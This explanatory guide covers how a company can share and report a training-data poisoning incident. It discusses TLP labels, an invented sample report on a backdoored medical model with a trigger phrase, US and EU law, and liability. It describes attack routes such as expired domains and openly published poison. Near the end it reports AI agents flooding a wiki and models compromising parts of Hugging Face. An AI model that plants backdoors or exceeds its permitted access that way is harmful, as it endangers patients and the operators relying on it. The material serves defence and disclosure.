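For now, the company should probably write a one-page report for people to read and attach a spreadsheet of hashes and addresses. It can add a STIX file for partners whose systems accept one.

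### The Traffic Light Protocol

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the set of information-sharing labels that CISA uses. Version 2.0 has four labels, plus a stricter form of the amber label, according to FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may see the information | Effect in the invented incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
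| RED | Only the individual recipients | A CISA analyst couldn't show the report to a colleague |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | The host could delete the records but couldn't pass on the warning |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | An ISAC could warn its members, but the host probably couldn't warn downloaders |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Many security teams could search for the domain, but the host couldn't post a public notice |
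| CLEAR | Anyone | Every downloader could see the warning, and so could the attacker |

Marking a sensitive warning AMBER could prevent a dataset's host from alerting people who downloaded the data. AMBER lets the host share the warning only within its own organisation and with its clients, which FIRST defines as people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from it. Somebody who downloads a free dataset doesn't receive such a service, so the host would need permission from the company that sent the warning to alert them.

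The rule can also stop a warning from reaching a supplier. Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), an organisation may not pass AMBER information to firms that provide it with ordinary outsourced services unless the sender agrees. A hospital that received an AMBER warning about a dataset would probably need the sender's permission before telling the company whose product used that dataset.

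A report labelled GREEN can reach more people, but if the sender doesn't define the community it can be shared with, that means the cybersecurity community. This might not include the engineers who assemble datasets. The company can fix this by adding a sentence, which CISA calls a caveat, saying that dataset hosts and AI developers are included. A caveat can also let one named organisation share the report more widely than the label allows.

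CISA says that recipients may use even AMBER+STRICT information to protect other organisations, without showing them the document. The host could therefore delete the records straight away and later ask for permission to explain why.

Traffic Light Protocol labels aren't legally binding. The US government follows them on information that companies volunteer, unless law or policy conflicts, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024). Some groups make the labels part of their operating rules, including the banking group FS-ISAC, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. CISA tells people to assume that information shared in conversation is CLEAR unless it is labelled, so the company should state the label before discussing the case on the phone.

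A report can carry several labels, as long as the sender marks where each one begins and ends. The company can therefore share the domain with many recipients and the trigger with only a few.

### What to hold back

If the company posted all the poisoned records on a public page as a warning, crawlers might collect them and add them to someone else's training set. The host can find the records without their text, but researchers who build detectors need samples. The company can send them these in a password-protected archive, as security researchers commonly do with malware.

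It is harder to decide whether to include the trigger in the report. Anyone who learns it could misuse a product that still contains the backdoor, and imitators could copy a design that worked. But other developers will struggle to find the backdoor without it. An OECD article points out that the security community can't weigh the benefits of disclosing a weakness against the risk of helping attackers without knowing what attackers can do. Little is publicly known about real poisoners, so the company will have to guess what they can do.

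The attacker already knows the trigger, so keeping it secret helps only to keep other people from using it. This matters most while customers are still using the poisoned model. The company should first give the trigger to the agencies and developers who can test for it, and publish it once the affected products are out of use. CISA asks people to send unpublished proofs of concept through its vulnerability page instead of ordinary email, and a working trigger arguably counts as one.

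Publishing a hash of the trigger wouldn't solve the problem. The hash would match only the exact wording, and someone could work out a short phrase by hashing millions of guesses until one matched.

Describing the training data could also reveal trade secrets. Competitors would learn little from the name of one public dataset, but they might find a full list of the company's sources and their proportions valuable. Recipients don't need that list to look for this attack. If CAISI wants to test the model, the company could let CAISI send the model questions without handing over its parameters. Some methods, including Microsoft's scanner, do need the model's files.

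Personal data can get into a report by accident. The hospital's question may describe a real patient, and the records may include the names of people who posted comments. Whatever the law requires, the company should replace the patient with an invented one. It then has to run the edited question to check that the trigger still works.

### A completed report

The following report uses invented names, dates and test results. Screening found 248 of the 250 poisoned records, but the company cannot know that it missed two, so it asks recipients to treat everything from the domain as suspect. CISA gets the whole report, while the dataset host gets only the GREEN part.

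| TLP:GREEN | Dataset hosts and AI developers may receive this part |
| --- | --- |
| Report | Number 1, December 4, 2026. Suspected poisoning of training data (ATLAS AML.T0020) |
| Source | The sender's own investigation. Also sent to the dataset host and a federal customer |
| Dataset | Open Clinical Questions, version 2.1; 2,000,000 records. Other versions not checked |
| Suspect records | 248 found among 5,000 from one domain. Screening may have missed some, so treat all 5,000 as suspect |
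| Indicators | Attachment A: the domain, 248 page addresses, and SHA-256 hashes of the records as the host published them |
| Dates | The host collected the pages on March 14, 2026. All 248 show edits from the previous afternoon |
| Caution | The site's owner may be a victim |
| Permission | The host may publish a notice with the dataset's name, version and dates |

| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | CISA may also give this part to CAISI and the maker of the open-weight model |
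| --- | --- |
| Trigger | A four-word phrase, sent separately through CISA's encrypted form. Two of three variants also worked |
| Behaviour | The model recommends the same drug dose whatever the question |
| Affected models | Versions 4.0 and 4.1 of the sender's product, both fine-tuned from the same open-weight model. No known downstream models |
| Test | 100 questions, each asked once with the phrase and once without, at default settings. Bad answers: 91 with it, 0 without. The original open-weight model gave 0 with it |
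| Confidence | High that the phrase causes the answer. Moderate that these records taught it, since retraining is unfinished. Moderate that someone planted them on purpose. No view on who |
| Action so far | Customers warned. Retraining without the 5,000 records has begun |
| Not for onward sharing | The sender's name and its customers' sector |
| Request | Has anyone else reported this domain? |

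When the company finishes retraining the model, it should send an update under the same report number so that recipients correct the first version instead of counting a second attack.

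## What the law protects when a company shares

The company's report casts suspicion on a website whose owner may be innocent, and it describes a dangerous fault in the company's own product. Before the company sends it, its lawyers will want to know who could sue over it and who else could obtain it. In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act), which covers companies that voluntarily share certain information about cyber threats. The Act doesn't specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

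### What counts as a threat

The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Both definitions depend on the term "cybersecurity threat", which the Act defines as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information it holds. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects as free speech and actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service or licence.

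A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, a trick that gets a legitimate user to unwittingly help the attacker, or the harm an incident caused. Any other feature of a cybersecurity threat also qualifies, unless another law forbids disclosing it. A vulnerability can be in hardware, software, a process or a procedure, as long as it could help somebody defeat a security control.

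A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The term excludes anything that substantially harms somebody else's system or accesses it without permission. The company's filter for the suspect domain qualifies, but breaking into the attacker's server to delete the pages would not.

The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains these terms with examples, including domain names, file hashes, malware samples and flaws that a publisher finds in its own software. None of the examples involves training data, and the guidance doesn't have the force of law.

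### Three ways to plant the poison

Whether the Act covers a warning about poisoned data may depend on how the attacker poisoned the data. The Act clearly covers the warning if the attacker broke into a system and changed the data. If the attacker took over an expired domain or published the text openly, the conclusions below are interpretation, not settled law.

Suppose an intruder gets into the dataset host's systems and alters 250 records. This is a cybersecurity threat because it is an unauthorised effort to harm the integrity of stored information. The two departments' list of what a victim may share includes the time of the access, the files the intruder reached and the resulting damage. The host could therefore send other developers the hashes of the altered records with little doubt that the law protects it.

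Suppose the attacker buys an expired domain that the dataset still links to. As its owner, the attacker may put anything on it, and developers' software then downloads the new pages without anyone breaking in. An opposing lawyer could argue that nothing unauthorised happened.

The Act probably covers this. The definition requires the effort to harm the information to be unauthorised, and nobody gave the buyer permission to corrupt a developer's training data. It also covers actions taken "through" a system, so the attacker doesn't have to enter one. The clause on tricking legitimate users also fits well, because the developer's own staff or software fetches the poisoned data. That clause requires the trick to help defeat a security control, such as a hash check or a filter, so it applies more clearly to a developer that screens its data than to one that checks nothing.

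A company can also avoid much of the argument by reporting the outdated link as a vulnerability in how people download the dataset. The two departments point out that a vulnerability, unlike a threat, doesn't have to involve harm.

The hardest case is false text published openly for crawlers to collect. The First Amendment protects much false speech, and a person who writes nonsense on their own website has usually done nothing unauthorised. The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed faulty code to AI crawlers, could call it a protest. An attacker who posts the text in somebody else's comment section may have broken only the site's terms of service, which isn't enough by itself.

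There is still a reasonable argument for covering a backdoor. Someone who pairs an odd phrase with the same drug dose in 250 unrelated records isn't trying to persuade a reader of anything, so a court could treat that as tampering with a machine instead of as speech. The argument is much weaker for text that slants a model's opinions, such as praise for one aircraft maker over another, because such text looks like ordinary opinion and may be ordinary opinion.

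Reporting the backdoor itself as a vulnerability helps in some of these cases. A backdoor that switches off a model's safety training arguably defeats a security control. It is less clear what control a backdoor defeats when it makes a model recommend the wrong dose, although the poisoned data may have got past the company's screening.

The company in the invented incident doesn't know how the text reached the website. All 248 pages it found were edited on the same afternoon, which could mean that someone broke into the site or that its owner changed it. The two departments allow companies to share unexplained problems in industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines, if the problems appear to be associated with a cybersecurity threat. In one of their examples, an ISAC warns its members that a controller responds in an irregular and potentially harmful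 way under specific conditions. That description nearly fits a backdoor. The company should write down why it suspects tampering so that it can later show it had grounds.

This doubt isn't a good reason to delay a warning. Sharing that falls outside the Act doesn't get its protection, but that alone doesn't make it illegal. An accurate private message asking a dataset host to check one domain probably carries little legal risk anyway.

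### What the company must do first

The Act protects the company only if it shares for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect systems or information from a threat or vulnerability. As an example of sharing that wouldn't qualify, the two departments describe a competitor that names the victim of an attack to sell its own product. The company could tell hospitals how to check for the backdoor, but it shouldn't expect protection if its only reason for telling them that a rival used the same dataset is to win their business.

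The company should also send extracts instead of everything it has. The departments say that the whole contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably include much that isn't an indicator, and they apply the same limit to network logs sent in bulk. The suspect records and their hashes are therefore safer to share than all 2,000,000 records or a month of hospital conversations. A complete copy of the model is harder to judge, because the company could compare it to a malware sample, which companies may share, but most of the model has nothing to do with the backdoor. The company would be wise to get a separate confidentiality agreement before sending the model to CAISI for testing.

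A company needs to take more care with personal data, because a mistake can make it lose all of the Act's protections. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove anything it knows is personal information about a specific individual and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice list medical records as an example of information that is unlikely to be directly related to a threat.

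The company should therefore remove anything that identifies the patient or other commenters, but it can probably keep the name of the account that posted the bad records. The departments treat the sender's address on a malicious email as part of the indicator, and the account name has much the same role here.

Recipients must also protect shared indicators against unauthorised access and follow any lawful restrictions the sender sets, which gives Traffic Light Protocol labels some legal weight. If the dataset host publishes a warning that the company marked AMBER, the host could lose the Act's protection for that disclosure.

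### How the recipient changes the protection

The strongest protection is against lawsuits. If somebody sues a company for sharing an indicator and the company met the Act's conditions, the court must promptly dismiss the case. But this protection depends on whom the company told and, if it told the federal government, on the route it used.

| Recipient | Shield against lawsuits over the sharing |
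| --- | --- |
| The dataset host, an ISAC or another company | Yes |
| CISA, by email, web form or automated feed | Yes |
| Another federal agency, in a follow-up about an indicator that CISA already has | Yes |
| The company's own federal regulator, about a cybersecurity threat | Yes |
| Any other federal agency, contacted first | No, though most other protections apply |
| A foreign government | No |

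The company should therefore email CISA before it tells the federal customer's security office, the NSA or CAISI. It can contact all of them on the same day, but the shield would cover its messages to the others only if they follow up on an indicator that CISA already has. If the company writes to another agency first, the shield doesn't cover that message, even if the agency forwards it to CISA at once. The order matters less for the FBI, because the two departments say that reporting a crime to law enforcement generally raises no liability issues.

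The email doesn't need any special wording. It also works better for reporting a poisoned dataset than CISA's automated feed, which accepts only a standard set of fields.

The shield against lawsuits is only for private organisations. A state or county hospital can share indicators under the Act and gets most of the other protections, but not this one. The shield covers dealings with most foreign companies, so an American developer can warn a dataset host in France. It doesn't cover a message to Britain's NCSC, which is one more reason for an American company to let CISA alert foreign agencies.

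ANCHOR-CI, the advisory council that CISA manages, is exempt from open-meeting rules but has no liability protection of its own. A member that mentions a suspicious domain at a meeting would have to rely on the 2015 Sharing Act for protection. Speaking in a meeting isn't one of the Act's approved ways to share information with CISA, so the member should email the domain to CISA beforehand.

Indicators that a company sends to the federal government also get several protections that don't apply between companies:

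- Journalists, competitors and others can't obtain them through federal or state freedom-of-information laws.
- The company doesn't give up legal privilege or trade secret protection by sending them.
- Federal and state regulators can't use them to take enforcement action over the company's lawful activities, though they may use them when writing cyber security rules.
- The government must treat them as commercial and proprietary information if the company marks them that way.

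If the company's lawyers commissioned an internal investigation, sending their memo to the dataset host could waive privilege, and the Act wouldn't prevent that. The host needs only the domain and the hashes, so the company can leave the memo out.

The limit on regulators is also narrow, because it covers only their use of the indicators that the company shared. If a doctor tells a health regulator about the bad advice, the regulator can presumably investigate in the usual way.

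### Antitrust

Companies worry about competition law because the members of a sharing group are often rivals. Under the Act, private organisations don't break federal or state antitrust laws by exchanging indicators or helping each other with a cybersecurity threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanging prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

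The ban on boycotts could affect how companies respond to data poisoning. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum may tell each other that a dataset is poisoned, and each may then stop using it. But if they agreed not to buy from the firm that sold the dataset, the firm could call that agreement a boycott. It is safer for the members to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself.

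The limit on sharing customer lists could delay a warning. Suppose the company learns that a rival's medical product used the same dataset. The two companies can exchange the trigger and the hashes, but they shouldn't swap lists of hospitals to see which ones need a warning. Each can warn its own customers, or both can ask Health-ISAC to alert its members.

Antitrust risk would probably stay low even if the Act expired. In May 2014, before Congress passed the Act, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement protects companies less than an exemption would, because it is only a policy and doesn't stop private lawsuits. It also doesn't mention poisoned data, so it would help if Congress provided the clearer antitrust guidance that the Frontier Model Forum has requested.

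### What the Act leaves out

The Act protects the company when it shares information about the attack, but doesn't protect it from claims over the attack itself. A patient who received the wrong dose can still sue, and a hospital can still claim that the product wasn't what the contract promised.

It also doesn't protect the company from claims about how the company obtained its training data. If the company copied articles without permission, the publisher can sue for copyright infringement even if some of the articles were poisoned. A report that lists the company's data sources could help the publisher. The freedom-of-information exemption makes the list harder to obtain from the government, but it doesn't apply to the dataset host or other private recipients. This is another reason to name only the affected dataset.

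CISA runs an older programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, that gives companies some extra protection in lawsuits. Nobody may directly use a company's submission in a civil case without its consent. The two departments say that a company can use this programme and the 2015 Sharing Act together if it meets the requirements of both. The programme protects only the submission, so the patient's lawyers could still ask the company for its own records of what happened.

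Sharing information doesn't fulfil any duty a company has to report a security problem under a contract or a law. For example, if a contract requires the company to notify hospitals within three days, emailing CISA doesn't meet that requirement.

### Who may owe what after a poisoning

The Act doesn't specify who pays for the harm, so ordinary contract and tort law would apply, much of which varies by state. The table lists the most likely claims in the hypothetical incident, based on a general reading of how such claims work. A court could disagree on any of them.

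| Who might claim | Against whom | Likely basis | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital | The company | Promises in the contract about quality, security or notice | Contract terms that limit damages |
| An injured patient | The company or the hospital | Negligence, or a defective product | Proving that the poisoned answer caused the injury |
| The company | The dataset host or the maker of the open-weight model | Negligence or breach of contract | Free licences often disclaim responsibility |
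| The website's owner | The company | Damage to the owner's reputation | The Act's shield, if the company met its conditions |
| Anyone harmed | The attacker | Fraud or deliberate harm | Finding the attacker and proving intent |

The company is the most exposed to liability because it chose the data, trained the model and sold the product. Its liability would depend largely on whether it took reasonable care. A patient's lawyer could point to *AI Data Security*, guidance from the NSA and its partners, and ask why the company hadn't checked hashes or screened its records. The guidance isn't binding, but following it would be useful evidence of care. The company could answer that 250 records in two million were very hard to find and that screening would have missed a well-disguised attack.

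That defence gets much weaker once the company knows about the backdoor. If it keeps selling the product for another month, a court is unlikely to care how well the attacker hid the records. The hospital may also share the blame if its doctors keep using the product without checking the answers after it receives a warning.

The dataset host's legal position after a warning is less certain. Under the Act, receiving an indicator doesn't create a duty to warn others or to act on it, so nobody can sue the host on the basis of the Act alone. An injured patient might still argue that ordinary negligence law required the host to remove records it knew to be dangerous, and the company's dated email would be good evidence of what the host knew. But a court might decide that a host of free data owes no duty to a patient it has never dealt with. The host can easily reduce the risk by taking the records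 down while it investigates.

The website's owner has the most direct complaint about the sharing itself. If the company wrongly tells CISA and the dataset host that the domain is malicious, the Act should still protect the company, as long as it shared a genuine indicator for a cybersecurity purpose. A public accusation is riskier because the owner may be a victim, and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice say that sharing a victim's identity widely or publicly is less likely to count as having a cybersecurity purpose. Any public notice should therefore leave out the domain.

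### Lapses and extensions

The Act originally ran for ten years. Since then, Congress has extended it only for short periods, usually in government funding bills.

| Law or bill | The Act's protections run until |
| --- | --- |
| The original Act | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law of November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Appropriations law signed on February 3, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
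| Stopgap funding law of autumn 2026 | December 11, 2026 |
| House bill introduced on December 8, 2026 | March 19, 2027, if it becomes law |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) records the act's first extension. The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to a law firm's account, Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Congress then moved the expiry date to December 11, as Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* reported when the House approved the change.

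The Act's protections lapsed for a few days in January, until the February law restored them. In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, confirmed that they were in force until December 11. Some reports give the impression that the Act is no longer in force. For example, Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, wrote in December that Congress had let the protections lapse in January.

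Congress hasn't yet prevented another lapse. The House bill would extend the Act until March, but as of December 8 lawmakers had only introduced it, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The Senate was still negotiating a larger year-end package.

Even after the Act expires, it will protect sharing that took place before then, so the company's first report, dated December 4, will stay protected if it met the conditions. The update that the company plans to send after retraining might not be. Congress could again make an extension retroactive, but the company can't count on that, so by December 11 it should send any useful indicators it already has.

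It is hard to tell how much the lapses have reduced sharing. The Congressional Research Service warned that if the Act expires, companies may be less willing to share and the market for cyber security services may collapse. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He said the uncertainty might still have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

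That is only one person's impression, but it makes sense. Members of established groups have contracts, habits and lawyers who already know the rules. Dataset hosts and small AI companies are more likely to have none of these. Short extensions may therefore do the most damage to the sharing needed to counter data poisoning.

### The fight over a longer renewal

Three bills would extend the Act through 2035. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two of them with support from both parties. One would extend the Act without changes, and the other would rename it the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act and cover the period when it had lapsed. The third bill, from Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, would make some changes to the Act and give it a different new name. The committee approved it unanimously, but the full House hadn't voted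 on it by early October.

A simple extension wouldn't add anything about AI, and Roll Call describes no AI provision in the other two bills. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would "absolutely" like Congress to update them. Daniel's example was distillation, a method of copying a rival's model. Daniel suggested a medium-term extension of the current Act to give Congress time to write the new definitions.

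Congress could cover data poisoning with a fairly small change to the Act. It could say that a cybersecurity threat includes a deliberate effort to plant hidden behaviour in an AI system through its training data, and that dataset versions, record hashes and triggers can be indicators. This would settle the question of expired domains and most of the question about published text. The wording would have to be narrow, because if it covered every attempt to influence a model's output, companies could use the Act to share lists of websites that publish opinions they dislike.

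Free speech is already the main issue in the Senate, but for a different reason. Rand Paul, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include an amendment that stops the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters says Paul is confusing the Act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with social media companies under President Biden angered Paul. The Act mostly concerns technical information about attacks, and its definition of a threat already excludes protected speech. Paul's concern may be legitimate, but Congress could address it in a separate law.

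Privacy was a bigger concern when Congress first debated the Act in 2015, because companies might pass personal data to the government. The Congressional Research Service says recent reviews by inspectors general haven't found that anyone shared such data in violation of the Act. Warnings about poisoned data could make violations more likely, since they may include training records or users' questions, which often contain names.

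Business groups want the Act renewed soon. In November they asked Congress to add a ten-year extension to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers treat as must-pass (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Supporters say the Act has already proved its worth. Wiley Connect credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. The FBI official it quotes praised the telephone companies' cooperation, but that praise doesn't show that they would have refused to help without the Act.

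A longer renewal looks more likely in 2027. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to replace Paul as the committee's chair. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the law unchanged for ten years. The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years.

### The White House memorandum

On December 7, 2026, the White House told regulators to "immediately review" their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage companies to share information voluntarily with the government and each other (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

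Stan, drawing on a Bloomberg report, wrote that agencies have 12 months to propose ways to reduce the legal risk for companies that report incidents, including those that no law requires them to disclose. The aim is a safe harbour, a legal promise that information volunteered in good faith won't be used against the company that gave it. Companies would still have to fix the problems they report.

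A safe harbour could go further than the 2015 Sharing Act. The Act protects a company from a lawsuit for emailing CISA about an incident, while a safe harbour might protect it from a regulator's penalty for the incident itself. A company that finds a backdoor in its own product has much more reason to fear that penalty than a lawsuit about sharing a domain name.

The memorandum has limits. A regulator can promise not to fine a company under its own rules, but it generally can't stop a patient from suing or a hospital from enforcing its contract. The president also can't extend the Act without Congress. For now, a company can't rely on the memorandum, because agencies have only just been told to start work.

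Health regulators could make the promise of protection useful against data poisoning by extending it to a company that finds poisoned records, reports them quickly and withdraws the affected product. They should exclude a company that knew about the danger and kept selling, because it could otherwise wait until a patient was harmed, send a report and claim protection.

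## When reporting is compulsory

So far the company in the invented incident has chosen whom to tell. Some laws would remove that choice, though few would have required the company to report the 250 poisoned records when it found them. Cybersecurity laws generally apply once somebody has compromised a system or its data, which arguably happens as soon as a model learns a backdoor. Laws written for AI mostly apply once somebody gets hurt, and a backdoor can remain in a product for years before that happens. Several of the most relevant laws haven't taken effect yet.

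### The US critical infrastructure law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. Congress left the details to a CISA rule, which is late. The law required CISA to propose the rule by March 15, 2024 and finalize it within 18 months of publishing the proposal, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal that April but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA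 Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1 and that the review was still under way on November 10.

For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The company's federal customer is one of them, and under CISA's guidelines it has one hour to report after its security staff identify a possible compromise. The company's warning to that customer will therefore probably reach CISA almost immediately, whether or not the company has written to CISA itself.

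The text of the final rule isn't public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the 2024 proposal is the best guide to how it will treat poisoning. The proposal covered hospitals with at least 100 beds and firms of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, which would include the company. They would have to report an incident if, for example, it caused a substantial loss of a system's integrity or seriously affected the safety of their operations. A backdoor that changes drug doses fits that description fairly well, but one that makes a chatbot praise an aircraft maker probably doesn't.

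CIRCIA covers only acts committed without lawful authority, so, as with the 2015 Sharing Act, it is unclear whether it covers false text that an attacker publishes openly for crawlers to collect. The final rule may also be narrower than the proposal. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations and to match other federal reporting rules, and CISA held more public meetings in June. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggested that those meetings might show how CISA would settle the main disputes.

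CISA's reporting form could make poisoning hard to recognise even where the law covers it. The version released on November 9 has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it uses terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. The identifying number for training data poisoning comes from ATLAS, a separate catalogue. CISA hasn't said whether it will use this form for CIRCIA reports. Adding a question about training data now would take little work.

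### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with training data or pre-trained components. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and those in many products that need outside safety approval, such as medical devices.

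The duty to report an attack is in Article 73, not Article 15, which covers how companies build a system. Article 73 applies only to a "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases.

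The definition therefore covers poisoning only if it causes harm. It includes indirect harm, so harm to a patient whose doctor followed the poisoned model's advice should count. The provider has to report once there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, even if it doesn't know why the system failed. The company therefore couldn't wait for a retraining comparison to prove that the 250 records caused the failure.

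The test for disrupted infrastructure is harder to meet, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a disruption is serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and irreversible if, for instance, nobody can restore essential data such as patient records, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A hospital can switch off a model that gives bad advice, but if an attacker used a backdoor to make an AI agent corrupt the hospital's records and their backups, the disruption might meet both conditions.

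Under *Article 73*, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so it should keep an untouched copy of the poisoned model before retraining. The article also requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

None of this binds the company yet. In September 2025, the European Commission published its guidance and a reporting template and expected the duty to start in August 2026, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Parliament and Council then postponed most of the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use,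 and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement applies only to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading the reporting duty began on August 2, 2026. But no system falls under the duty yet, because the provisions that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give the later dates for incident reporting as well.

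Some products will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will generally fall under them only if its design then changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. Lawyers could disagree about whether retraining a model on cleaned data is a significant design change. If it is, a company would unfortunately take on new duties by removing poisoned data.

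A company whose product is a medical device reports deaths and injuries under the EU's separate device rules, not the AI Act. A similar exception covers other high-risk uses whose providers already report under equivalent EU laws. Under the AI Act, those providers have to file only the reports about fundamental rights.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. It began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

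The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. Developers who sign the code have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

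The five-day category could cover some poisoning before it harms anyone. Breaking into a developer's servers and altering its training data would look like a cybersecurity breach. Poisoned comments that the developer's own crawler collects from a public web page are much harder to classify as one.

This duty would fall on a model's maker, so it wouldn't apply to the invented company, which only fine-tunes somebody else's model. It wouldn't apply to that model's maker here either, because the original model passed the company's test and the poison came in later.

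OpenAI's reports show how uncertain the threshold for compulsory reporting is. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) describes a report about AI agents that filled a dormant German wiki with their own messages. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed, so the event didn't obviously meet the definition of a serious incident. OpenAI also reported to the AI Office after its models compromised parts of Hugging Face in July. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the law did require that report, but may not require one for future incidents.

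### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Europe's cybersecurity laws are more likely to cover a backdoor that nobody has used. NIS2, a 2022 directive that each member state puts into its own law, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and cloud computing. It defines an incident as any event that compromises data or services, including their integrity. Organisations must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage to other people.

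A hospital that learns of a backdoor in its dosing software could therefore have to report it before the software has hurt anybody. It would have to send its national authority or cyber emergency team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The Commission has proposed amendments to NIS2, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, so these deadlines apply for now.

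The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, according to Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*. A manufacturer must report a severe incident affecting its product's security, again with a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. An incident can be severe without causing damage if it could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions. Poisoned training data arguably qualifies when it lets an attacker control what the product recommends, but regulators haven't settled this. Medical devices are exempt, so each of the company's possible products falls under either this law or the device rules.

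### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which almost certainly excludes the invented company. Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

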